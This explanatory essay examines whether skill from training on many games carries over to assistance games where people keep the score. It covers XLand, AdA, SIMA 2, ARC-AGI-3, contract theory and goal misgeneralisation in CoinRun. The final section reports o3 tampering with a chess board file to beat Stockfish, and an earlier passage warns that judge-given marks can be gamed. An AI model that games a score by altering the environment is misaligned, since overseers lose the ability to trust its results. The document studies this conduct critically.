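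Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The right response is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant gets only one try, acting at once is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong response, which also subtracts 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, more than asking. Asking first therefore makes more sense when a mistake is hard to correct, such as baking Alice a cherry pie when she wanted apple, than when she can easily correct it, such as showing her the wrong search result.

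In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. It asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to produce this behaviour.

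Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one model of the user for the assistant and a different one for the test, which makes the result more believable, but both were role-playing language models. The probabilities also depend on how well the language model judges what fits, and if the true meaning isn't on the list, the assistant can't consider it.

### Training on hidden tasks

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the whole plan. The researchers trained an assistant with 8 billion parameters to work with a simulated user on mathematics, coding and writing. The user has information about the task that the assistant lacks. The reward is the score for the finished task minus a small penalty for the user's effort, measured by the number of turns and length of messages.

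At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, submit the last draft it showed, or write a new one. Before showing a new draft, it predicts how the user will reply. If it predicts a complaint, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to a fixed number of times. During training, the assistant learns from the simulated user's actual replies. The researchers also ask the simulated user afterwards how it would have replied to the discarded drafts.

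This resembles AssistanceZero's human head, which also predicts the person's next move and uses the prediction in planning. In both cases, the prediction gives the network much more to learn from than a single score at the end. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 79.6%, from 74.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. With the reward held constant, learning to predict replies also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

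Pushing the assistant to ask more questions lowered its score in all three areas. The number of clarifying questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an assistant handles uncertainty, as Shah's example of the Martians would suggest. But prediction can't replace asking when only the user has the information. The assistant can then only guess the reply, and Zeng and colleagues note that revising a draft based on that guess would make the assistant overconfident.

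Whether anyone has trained a language model in a full assistance game depends on what counts as one. No published work seems to have done so under that name. If it is enough to have a hidden goal, a fixed model of the user and a reward that depends on the goal, then Zeng and colleagues have done it, and Suh and colleagues have come very close. The approaches differ in what the assistant explicitly estimates:

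| Work | Assistant | Trained in the game | Explicit estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Minecraft player | Yes | The goal and the person's next action |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Language model | No | The goal and the user's possible replies |
| Suh and colleagues | Language model | Yes | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Language model | Yes | The user's next reply |

None of the three language-model projects combines training in the game with explicit probabilities over goals. The formal definition doesn't require explicit probabilities, because a policy can respond well to uncertainty without representing it in a readable form. But they could matter a good deal for safety. The case for deference depends on the assistant being unsure what people want, and developers can't easily check that if the uncertainty is spread through a network's weights.

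The simulated users are also fixed during training, so they don't learn how the assistant interprets them and adjust their behavior, as a person trying to teach it would. Zeng and colleagues report results only with simulated users. They simulate these users with a prompted model, the kind that transferred poorly to people in Suh and colleagues' study.

All these training games need some specification of the right answer, such as the blueprint, a set of tests, a reference solution or a written intent. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) try to do without one. Their coding assistant learns from existing text, without inferring a goal, to increase the user's *empowerment* (the ability to bring about the changes they want) and to step aside when an important decision comes up.

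In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them. This kind of assistant can leave difficult choices to the programmer, who is there to make them. That helps less when the person is away, like Alice, who wants the pie to be in the oven by the time she gets home.

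## What agents trained on many games are told and what they learn

The online commenter who connected CIRL with game-playing was responding to agents that had trained on hundreds of thousands of games. Whether such training helps an agent cope with an unstated reward depends partly on what the games left unstated. A game can leave three things unstated: how the world responds to actions, what counts as success, and the score so far.

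According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the company's board-game program AlphaZero started with the basic rules of chess, shogi and Go and beat the world-champion programs, but had to train from scratch on each game. Its successor, MuZero, isn't given the rules to plan with. It learns to predict how good a position is, which moves are promising and what reward will follow.

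The table compares these two with five later cases. XLand is the set of games that prompted the comment, and AdA is an agent that DeepMind trained on a harder version of it. SIMA 2 plays commercial video games. The Game of Hidden Rules and ARC-AGI-3 are puzzles that test whether a player can work out rules for itself. The last row shows the assistant in the 2016 CIRL model.

| System | How the world works | The goal | The score |
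|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given | To win | Result of each game |
| MuZero | Learned, not given for planning | To win or collect points | Given |
| XLand agent (2021) | Learned by playing | Stated at every step | Used in training, not shown during play |
| AdA (2023) | Partly stated, partly hidden | Stated at every step | Shown during play |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | Learned from people's play and its own | Stated as an instruction | Used in training, not shown during play |
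| Game of Hidden Rules (2025) | Hidden | To clear the board | One point lost for each rejected move |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Hidden | Hidden, apart from an instruction to win | The player sees when a level ends |
| CIRL assistant (2016) | Given | Hidden | Never shown |

Only the CIRL assistant has neither a stated goal nor any signal of success.

### How XLand makes its games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground where a program builds each task from a world, a game and a set of other players.

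The program makes a world by laying tiles on a grid to form floors at different heights, with ramps between them. It then adds objects in three colours and four shapes, such as a purple cube or a yellow pyramid, and places up to three players. Each player has a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or another player for three seconds. A grid of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts, not counting the objects.

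The game consists of a goal for each player. Goals combine simple facts about the world, such as "I am near the purple cube" or "the opponent can't see me", using "and" and "or". For example, a player might have to be near the purple cube or put the yellow sphere on the red floor. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. About 200 basic facts, combined into up to three options of three facts each, allow more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games.

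A match lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. A player earns one point for each step at which its goal is true.

At each step, the agent receives a first-person image, a reading of the forces on anything it is holding, and its goal. It doesn't receive its points. Training uses them to adjust the network, but during a match the agent has to detect success from the image. It evidently learns to do this, because the researchers found that activity inside the network clearly differed between scoring and non-scoring states.

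The network also makes a separate estimate of how well each option in a goal is likely to turn out. In one match, the agent could score by putting a black pyramid on the orange floor or by putting it near a yellow sphere. It set off for the floor. After about two and a half seconds it saw the sphere, the estimate for the second option jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

No player sees another player's goal. Some XLand games are fully cooperative, such as one in which both players score whenever the yellow pyramid is near the yellow sphere. Designers could turn such a game into an assistance game just by hiding the goal from one player while still rewarding that player for it. That player would then have to watch its partner to find out what to do. But in XLand every agent is given its own goal, so none has to learn it from anyone else.

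### Choosing what to practise

Most randomly chosen tasks teach an agent little, because it either fails completely or succeeds without effort. Before using a task for training, the system therefore has the agent and a player that moves at random each try it ten times. It keeps the task only if it passes three tests. With one possible choice of thresholds, these are:

- The agent never scores more than 450 out of 900, so it still has something to learn.
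- The agent beats the random player by at least two points in all ten attempts, so what it does makes a difference.
- The random player averages less than five points, so luck isn't enough.

The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds, and when one outperforms another on every measure, a copy of the better agent, with slightly altered settings, replaces the worse one. When Stooke and colleagues turned off the task selection, performance fell by about 65%.

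Training continued this way for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the last. The first two generations earned reward for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. An agent that earns ordinary points has a reason to leave things alone, because any change might undo a success it can't see. The alternating reward removed that reason and got the agents to explore.

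DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 200 billion steps. At normal speed, that would take roughly 850 years.

### Unfamiliar games with a stated goal

The researchers tested the final agent on 1,678 combinations of worlds and games that it had not trained on, with seven sets of opponents or partners. It scored at least one point in 95% of the tasks. The remaining 5% were impossible even for a person, apart from the occasional fault in the simulation. Many of these required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

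To compare games with very different maximum scores, Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score by the best score a mixture of their trained agents had achieved with the same goal. The median result was 112%, and the agent reached at least 82% in nine games out of ten. The agent was broadly competent by this measure, which compares it with other agents rather than with people or perfect play.

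The agent also played 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. In one task, the black cube and the yellow cube each had to be near the purple cube but not near each other. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at the result and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it found a correct arrangement by chance, inspected it and stopped. There was no on-screen signal of success, so the agent had to compare what it saw with the goal it had been given.

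In another test, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through a match, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as one that had started afresh with the new goal. This is encouraging for people who change their minds, as long as they tell the agent their new goal.

One of the failures is closer to the situation in CIRL. The agent would score if the other player stood on a certain floor, and the other player's hidden goal was to stay near the agent. The agent only had to walk to the floor and wait, but it never scored. Stooke and colleagues explain that it could succeed only by experimenting with the other player's behaviour, which it didn't do. It did experiment with objects, shuffling cubes for most of a minute to see what worked.

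After 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task, the agent learned to lead the other player to the floor. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the same amount of practice raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while new agents trained from scratch for 30 minutes reached only 9%. Broad experience therefore gave the agent a large head start in learning new skills, even one it had shown no sign of before. But the agent received points during this practice, which the CIRL assistant never sees.

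### Working out how a world behaves

In the original XLand, the physics is the same in every world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, adds *production rules*, which vary between worlds and determine what happens when certain objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both may disappear and a purple cube may take their place. The designers can show the agent a rule, hide part of it, or reveal only that it exists. This version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

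The team's agent, AdA, gets several tries at the same task. Each try lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory. Suppose it has to hold a purple cube and there isn't one. One hidden rule makes the yellow sphere and the black pyramid destroy each other, and another turns the sphere and the black cube into a purple cube. If AdA tries the pyramid first, it ruins that attempt, but on the next one it can leave the pyramid alone and try the black cube.

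AdA's network doesn't change between attempts. During training, the agent played each task between one and six times in a row, which rewarded it for using early attempts to do better in later ones. In effect, it learned a method of learning that uses only its memory. The researchers found that a standard recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has seen into one running summary, couldn't adapt this way. The versions that worked could look back at particular past moments. On new tasks designed by hand, AdA improved about as quickly as trained human players.

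This is good evidence for half of what the commenter hoped for. Training on many games can teach an agent to explore a world with unfamiliar rules, and the exploration takes only minutes. But AdA is given more information about the reward than the first XLand agent was. At every step it receives its goal and the points from its previous step, so it gets immediate feedback when something works. Destroying the yellow sphere also does no lasting harm, because the sphere is back for the next attempt.

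### Following instructions in new video games

People normally give instructions in ordinary language rather than as formulas about spheres and floors. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that can follow such instructions, as well as sketches and rows of emojis. It watches the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. The team built it by fine-tuning a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, on recordings of people playing, and then using reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

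Users can leave some details of a request unstated. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house. It can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous. But the user still decides what the task is and puts it into words.

SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in the ten training environments, and its training on games was essential to this. Without that training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of tasks in those environments and a larger one completed 7.0%, although the team worked hard on the prompts.

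The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft it succeeded at least once on 26 of the 50 kinds of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on their first attempts 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft, on a smaller selection of tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned the game within two or three tasks.

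Minecraft is a weaker test of performance in an unfamiliar game than it may appear, because Gemini was trained on a lot of text about it. The team chose ASKA partly because it is more recent.

### Letting a model set the tasks and keep the score

SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new game without human players. One Gemini model sets a task that seems achievable in the current situation, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

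The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking berries, putting out a campfire and opening a menu. At the start, the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it succeeded on all of them and earned a higher average mark than people with hours of experience.

The same kind of model gave both the training marks and these final marks, so some of the gain could come from learning what that kind of model marks highly. In a second test, after training with tasks that Gemini had chosen, the agent followed a person's instructions through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This gives some reassurance, because whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on a model's marks.

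The team also ran the cycle in realistic-looking city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates explorable worlds. The agent's marks rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes it had not practised in.

In this cycle, a judge gives the reward. The team wrote the marking instructions and adjusted them until the marks agreed with a small set of human comparisons between videos. SIMA 2 isn't uncertain about what those people wanted and has no incentive to find out, because its training depends only on the mark. This is useful for learning to put out campfires, where success is easy to see. When the mark doesn't match the quality of the result, it has the same weakness as the vacuum robot's approval button.

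### Games that don't explain themselves

In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player sees nine pieces on a six-by-six board with a bucket at each corner. The pieces come in four shapes and four colours. The player has to put every piece into a bucket, but a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. The rule might send squares to one bucket and stars to another, or it might depend on where a piece lies.

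*Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the game to study how reinforcement learners discover such rules. An accepted move scores 0 and a rejected one scores −1. The learner sees the current board and its last six successful moves. The researchers train it on single rules, and on combinations and sequences of rules to see whether learning one affects learning another. They compare two descriptions of the board. One lists the features at each position, which gives 144 possible actions, and the other lists the pieces, which gives 36.

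The feedback makes simple rules easy to find, at least for a player that reasons about them. If the rule depends only on shape, a player that tries each bucket in turn will make at most three mistakes per shape, or twelve in all.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of keys, and in some games can also click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, because these might give clues. An AI model's instructions are little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

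The first level of each game is an easy, wordless tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and a program checks that random play would almost never solve them. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. A typical attempt took seven or eight minutes.

An AI's score on a level depends on how many moves it takes compared with a fairly good human beginner. If the person took h moves and the AI took a, the score is (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

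In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, and the other three leading models that the Foundation tested scored lower. For comparison, an agent that finished only the first of five levels in every game, and took five times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.3%.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

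| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The November results on the standard harness come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In early December, the Foundation announced the results of its annual competition, which uses a separate set of secret games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection, so the largest companies' models are no longer the only programs that can find hidden rules.

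A harness can't solve the games without a capable model, though Constantin's title credits the harness. The Foundation saw this in its early tests with Claude Opus 4.6. A harness built at Duke University raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the score was 0% with or without it. The later results suggest that newer models can work out the rules of nearly all these games, but that the standard harness doesn't always let them make full use of what they learn.

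How general this ability is depends on how much the developers had prepared their models for the test. The Foundation believes that companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. When Gemini 3 took one of those tests, it used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt didn't include the colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation therefore made the secret games quite different from the public ones. This makes it harder to succeed by practising on similar games, but practice may still have helped.

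### A hidden rule compared with a hidden wish

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of these tests to a world in which nobody has stated the rules. An agent has to find out both how things work and what it should be trying to do. Finding this out from a person is hard for different reasons, which have little to do with how complicated the rule is.

An agent loses little by experimenting in ARC-AGI-3. Every extra move lowers its score, but it can restart a level, and the controls can include an undo button. Patient exploration can therefore achieve a lot without much understanding. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested an untrained program that mapped every state it reached and worked systematically through the promising actions it had not tried. In an early version of the test, it typically solved 30 of 52 levels, far more than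 the leading language models of the time. The same method would do harm in somebody's kitchen, where an assistant would break many things while finding out which ones mattered.

The rule is also a fixed piece of code, so an agent that finds a shortcut the designers never intended still wins the level. When the goal is to do what a person wants, such a shortcut is usually a failure. The Foundation expected agents to find shortcuts, and limited the credit for very fast solutions so that one of them couldn't distort the score.

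Finally, the code always gives the right answer. If a thousand rules are possible and the player can choose tests that halve the remaining candidates, ten tests are enough to find the rule. If a person who is wrong 10% of the time gives the answers instead, each answer carries only about half as much information, so the player needs at least 19 on average and can never be completely sure. This calculation still assumes that the player knows how often the person is wrong and that the person's wish doesn't change during the questions.

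## Whether game skill carries over when people keep the score

The online commenter's suggestion amounts to a two-stage design. Developers first train an agent on many games, then place it in a CIRL game with people, where it never sees a score.

Suppose Alice brings home an assistant that has played ten thousand games. It can plan, remember, handle objects and find out how an unfamiliar oven works. The second stage also needs some things that the games didn't supply:

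| What the second stage needs | What game training offers | Where else it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| A prior over what people want | Goals that a program put together, such as holding a purple cube | Text, and records of what people have asked for |
| A human model | Partners and opponents that are mostly other programs | Recordings of people, and conversations with them |
| Safe ways to try things out | Worlds that reset after each attempt | Questions, simulations, steps that are easy to undo |

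Game training could even teach an agent to act without asking when a mistake can't be undone. Say the assistant is 95% sure that Alice wants the old papers in the hall thrown away. Throwing them away is worth 1 if she does and −50 if she doesn't, for an average of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55. In a game that puts the papers back for the next attempt, the agent should go ahead, because it loses only one attempt and learns something from a mistake. An agent that has only played such games has had little reason to ask first.

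### The objection in five claims

The obvious objection is that skill from games, whose rules somebody wrote, won't carry over to everyday life, where most of the rules are unwritten. It combines several claims, and some are much stronger than others:

1. In every training game, a program can compute the score.
2. Skill learned from such scores doesn't extend to tasks without them.
3. Nobody can write out everything that people want, so no program can compute the score in real life.
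4. The agent has no other good way to learn what people want.
5. Even an agent that knew what people wanted might pursue something else.

The last of the five claims alone would be enough to make the design unsafe. Without it, the objection still holds if claim 3 is true and either claim 2 or claim 4 is also true.

Claim 1 is true of the games that DeepMind and others have used, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. An agent can learn from a score in training and then play without seeing one, as the XLand agent did.

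### Skills that carry over from games

Whether a skill stays tied to a score depends on the skill. An assistant in Alice's home has to act well, learn fixed rules such as how the oven works, and infer what she wants.

The evidence that game skill carries over is strongest for acting. Broad experience gave the XLand agent a large head start in learning new tasks. Games can also improve reasoning on tasks that don't look like games. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter language model play against itself. Practice at Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards, improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, more than it gained from studying 25,000 expert games. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie and colleagues trained an image-reading model on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. It then did better on mathematics problems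 with pictures, although it had seen no worked solutions.

Skill at finding a fixed hidden rule carries over too. AdA learned to explore worlds with unfamiliar physics, and the best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3.

All these tasks have right answers, however. Recent results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR rates tasks by how long they take people. In its original set, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

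The evaluation-design task is a small example of people keeping the score. METR's staff decided what was useful, and no program could have given a model feedback on its progress while it worked.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a related gap in everyday work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. The method of extrapolation may explain some of the difference, but a factor of 33 is large enough that much of it could come from real work being messier than tests.

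None of this evidence isolates the effect of games or shows that open-ended skill has stopped improving. Claim 2 is false as stated, because skill learned from scores clearly extends to other tasks. The weaker claim that this skill extends much less reliably to work only a person can judge is still defensible.

There is least evidence that game skill carries over to inferring what people want. AssistanceZero, which helped people build houses it had never seen, shows that an assistant can learn to infer new wishes. But it had practised the same game, with a human model based on recordings of people playing it. No published study seems to have tested whether practice at ordinary games makes an agent better at inferring a person's wishes elsewhere. Poker rewards players for guessing hidden cards from an opponent's bets, but the opponent wants to be misread, whereas Alice wants her assistant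 to understand her.

### What contracts leave out

The claim that nobody can write out everything people want has a long history in law and economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that people can almost never write one. Even a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

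Contracts have gaps because people can't think of every situation, and working out the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some things are also impossible to describe unambiguously or to prove in court, and people leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in reward design for each of these reasons, and conclude that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would have to give the right reward for every possible input-output pair. Claim 3 therefore still holds.

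Yet people do business with incomplete contracts every day. To explain how, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but later has to work in a room with a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because human contracts also contain *implied terms*. Anyone who smashed the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably feel ashamed.

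Programming in "don't break vases" would not be enough, since the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will hurt their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that, like the human worker, can predict which actions the community would condemn and count those actions as a loss.

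Learning norms differs from learning preferences because a norm belongs to a group. If Alice doesn't care about the vase in the shared hallway, a machine that learned only her preferences may have no reason to avoid breaking it, even though her neighbours would be angry. Children learn norms early, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite experiments in which very young children objected when someone broke an arbitrary rule of a game they had just learned. Computer games give an agent little practice at learning norms, because any move the program accepts is legal.

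A second result from contract theory suggests that more practice with scores could make things worse. Paying teachers according to test results may lead them to spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to pay these teachers a fixed salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for being considerate to other drivers, so it may be best to limit the reward for speed. In the two-stage design, a long first stage spent only on raising the score might likewise lead the system to neglect whatever isn't scored. METR's results are compatible with that, but also with judgment improving more slowly.

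### Learning unwritten rules from text

In 2018 it was hard to see how a machine would learn social norms. Large language models have since learned much of this from text, because people often write about what is rude, careless or unfair. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well GPT-4.5 could predict people's average rating of how appropriate a behaviour was, across 555 everyday scenarios. The model predicted the average more accurately than every individual person in the study. The tests with incomplete instructions showed that language models are also good at filling gaps in what someone says, at least when the speaker expects the listener to fill them.

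This undermines claim 4. A language model trained on text starts the second stage with a rough prior over human wishes and a rough model of people, two things that games don't supply. The commenter's picture should therefore be revised so that much of the agent's preparation for life with people comes from training on text, while games mainly teach it to act.

Part of the claim still holds. The 2025 study tested how well models predict the *average* rating, and the models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model wouldn't catch them all. An assistant can learn from text that most people want to keep family photographs, but only Alice can tell it which of the papers in the hall she wants. If she shares the hall with other people, the assistant also has to consider what they want, however well it understands her.

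### When several people keep the score

The 2016 model has one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies assistants that serve several people with different rewards. The assistant tries to maximise some combination of these rewards, such as the total or the reward of whoever does worst, and someone has to choose the combination. But each person tries to maximise their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative and much of the reasoning behind CIRL no longer applies.

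One difficulty arises even if everyone is honest. Suppose Alice and Ben share a flat and take turns choosing dinner. Their assistant watches, and will later cook for them.

| | Pizza | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Value to Ben | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Alice always chooses pizza and Ben always chooses curry. The assistant never sees anyone choose soup, so it never learns that soup is the best compromise. If it settles on pizza or curry, the pair loses 0.2 at every dinner. An assistant can serve a single person perfectly just by watching their choices, provided that person always picks the best option. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, however well each person chooses.

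People may also have reason to mislead the assistant. Carol moves in with two flatmates. She values soup at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and pizza at 0.1. The assistant lets each flatmate choose one dinner and from then on cooks whatever most of them chose, deciding ties at random. The other two choose curry and pizza. If Carol chooses soup, there is a three-way tie, and each later dinner is worth an average of (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33, to her. If she chooses curry, curry wins, and each later dinner is worth 0.4. Pretending to like curry best loses her 0.1 on the night she chooses and gains her about 0.07 every night after that, so she is ahead after two later dinners.

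This is an instance of a general theorem about voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that the only fixed rules under which everyone has a best strategy, whatever the others do, are those that let one person decide and those that allow only two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to cases where a demonstration matters little compared with what the assistant does later. They also ran a simulation with two people in which one tried to manipulate a standard IRL algorithm. Honest behaviour was best for that person when the two had compatible goals, but when their goals conflicted, the person did better by taking a path that misrepresented what they wanted.

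Demonstrations discourage pretending more than votes do, because Carol has to eat the curry she pretends to prefer. With three people, three options and equally long periods of demonstration and cooking, pretending helps in fewer cases than it would if people merely announced their favourites, and the difference is one ninth of all possible combinations of preferences. With long enough demonstrations, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who isn't almost indifferent between their top options. A follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), describes a method that gets around Gibbard's theorem when people first do some of the work themselves. The method allows more than two outcomes, lets nobody dictate the result, and makes honesty everyone's best strategy.

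That solution suits a powerful assistant rather badly. The more an assistant can do after watching briefly, the smaller the loss from a false demonstration is relative to the gain. People would therefore have more reason to fake demonstrations for an assistant that had learned from thousands of games to need very few of them.

### Competence that arrives without the aim

The last claim was that an agent might know what people want and pursue something else. In a simpler, historically earlier failure, an agent carries its skill over to a new setting but not the goal it was trained for.

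Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade game. The agent starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

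The reward was correct throughout, so better reward design would not have helped. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in training, and the agent learned the easier one. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in IRL, where several rewards fit the same behaviour, though here the ambiguous goal is the learner's own.

They found the same failure in other games:

- In one maze game, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.
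- In another, it earned points for opening chests, and keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

Such an agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how well things were going. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

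Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, even though an agent that ignored the coin would lose only about 1% of the available points in that training, assuming it still ran into the coin half the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find it anywhere in a level.

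This favours training on many different games, as long as the games differ in the right ways. The CoinRun levels had new obstacles and layouts each time, but the coin's position didn't vary. The researchers knew to vary it because they knew that the coin was the goal. Designers who can't write down what people want will find it harder to know which coincidences to remove from the training games.

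An assistant that gave some probability to both "get the coin" and "go right" would see the coin in the wrong place and ask, or pick it up on the way. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved the agents' results. But when agents used their internal state to decide when to ask, they asked only after making mistakes, seemingly because nothing inside the network represented the coin.

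That is a serious problem for the two-stage design, because an agent can't be unsure whether people care about the coin if it has no representation of coins. Training on scores in the first stage encourages a network to discard whatever doesn't affect the score, which may include things people care about in the second. An agent that keeps learning might recover. *CoinRun* (2023) describes one that kept learning in levels with the coin in new places, without any reward information there. It would go back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

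### Agents that know better

The CoinRun agent was a small network that wasn't trained on text. Modern language models can explain what coins and vases are, but some of them still pursue the score. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models were instructed to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they had no chance of beating. OpenAI's o3 didn't win a single game fairly. In 88% of its runs it tampered with the game, for example by editing the file that stored the board, even though plenty has been written about what counts as winning at chess.

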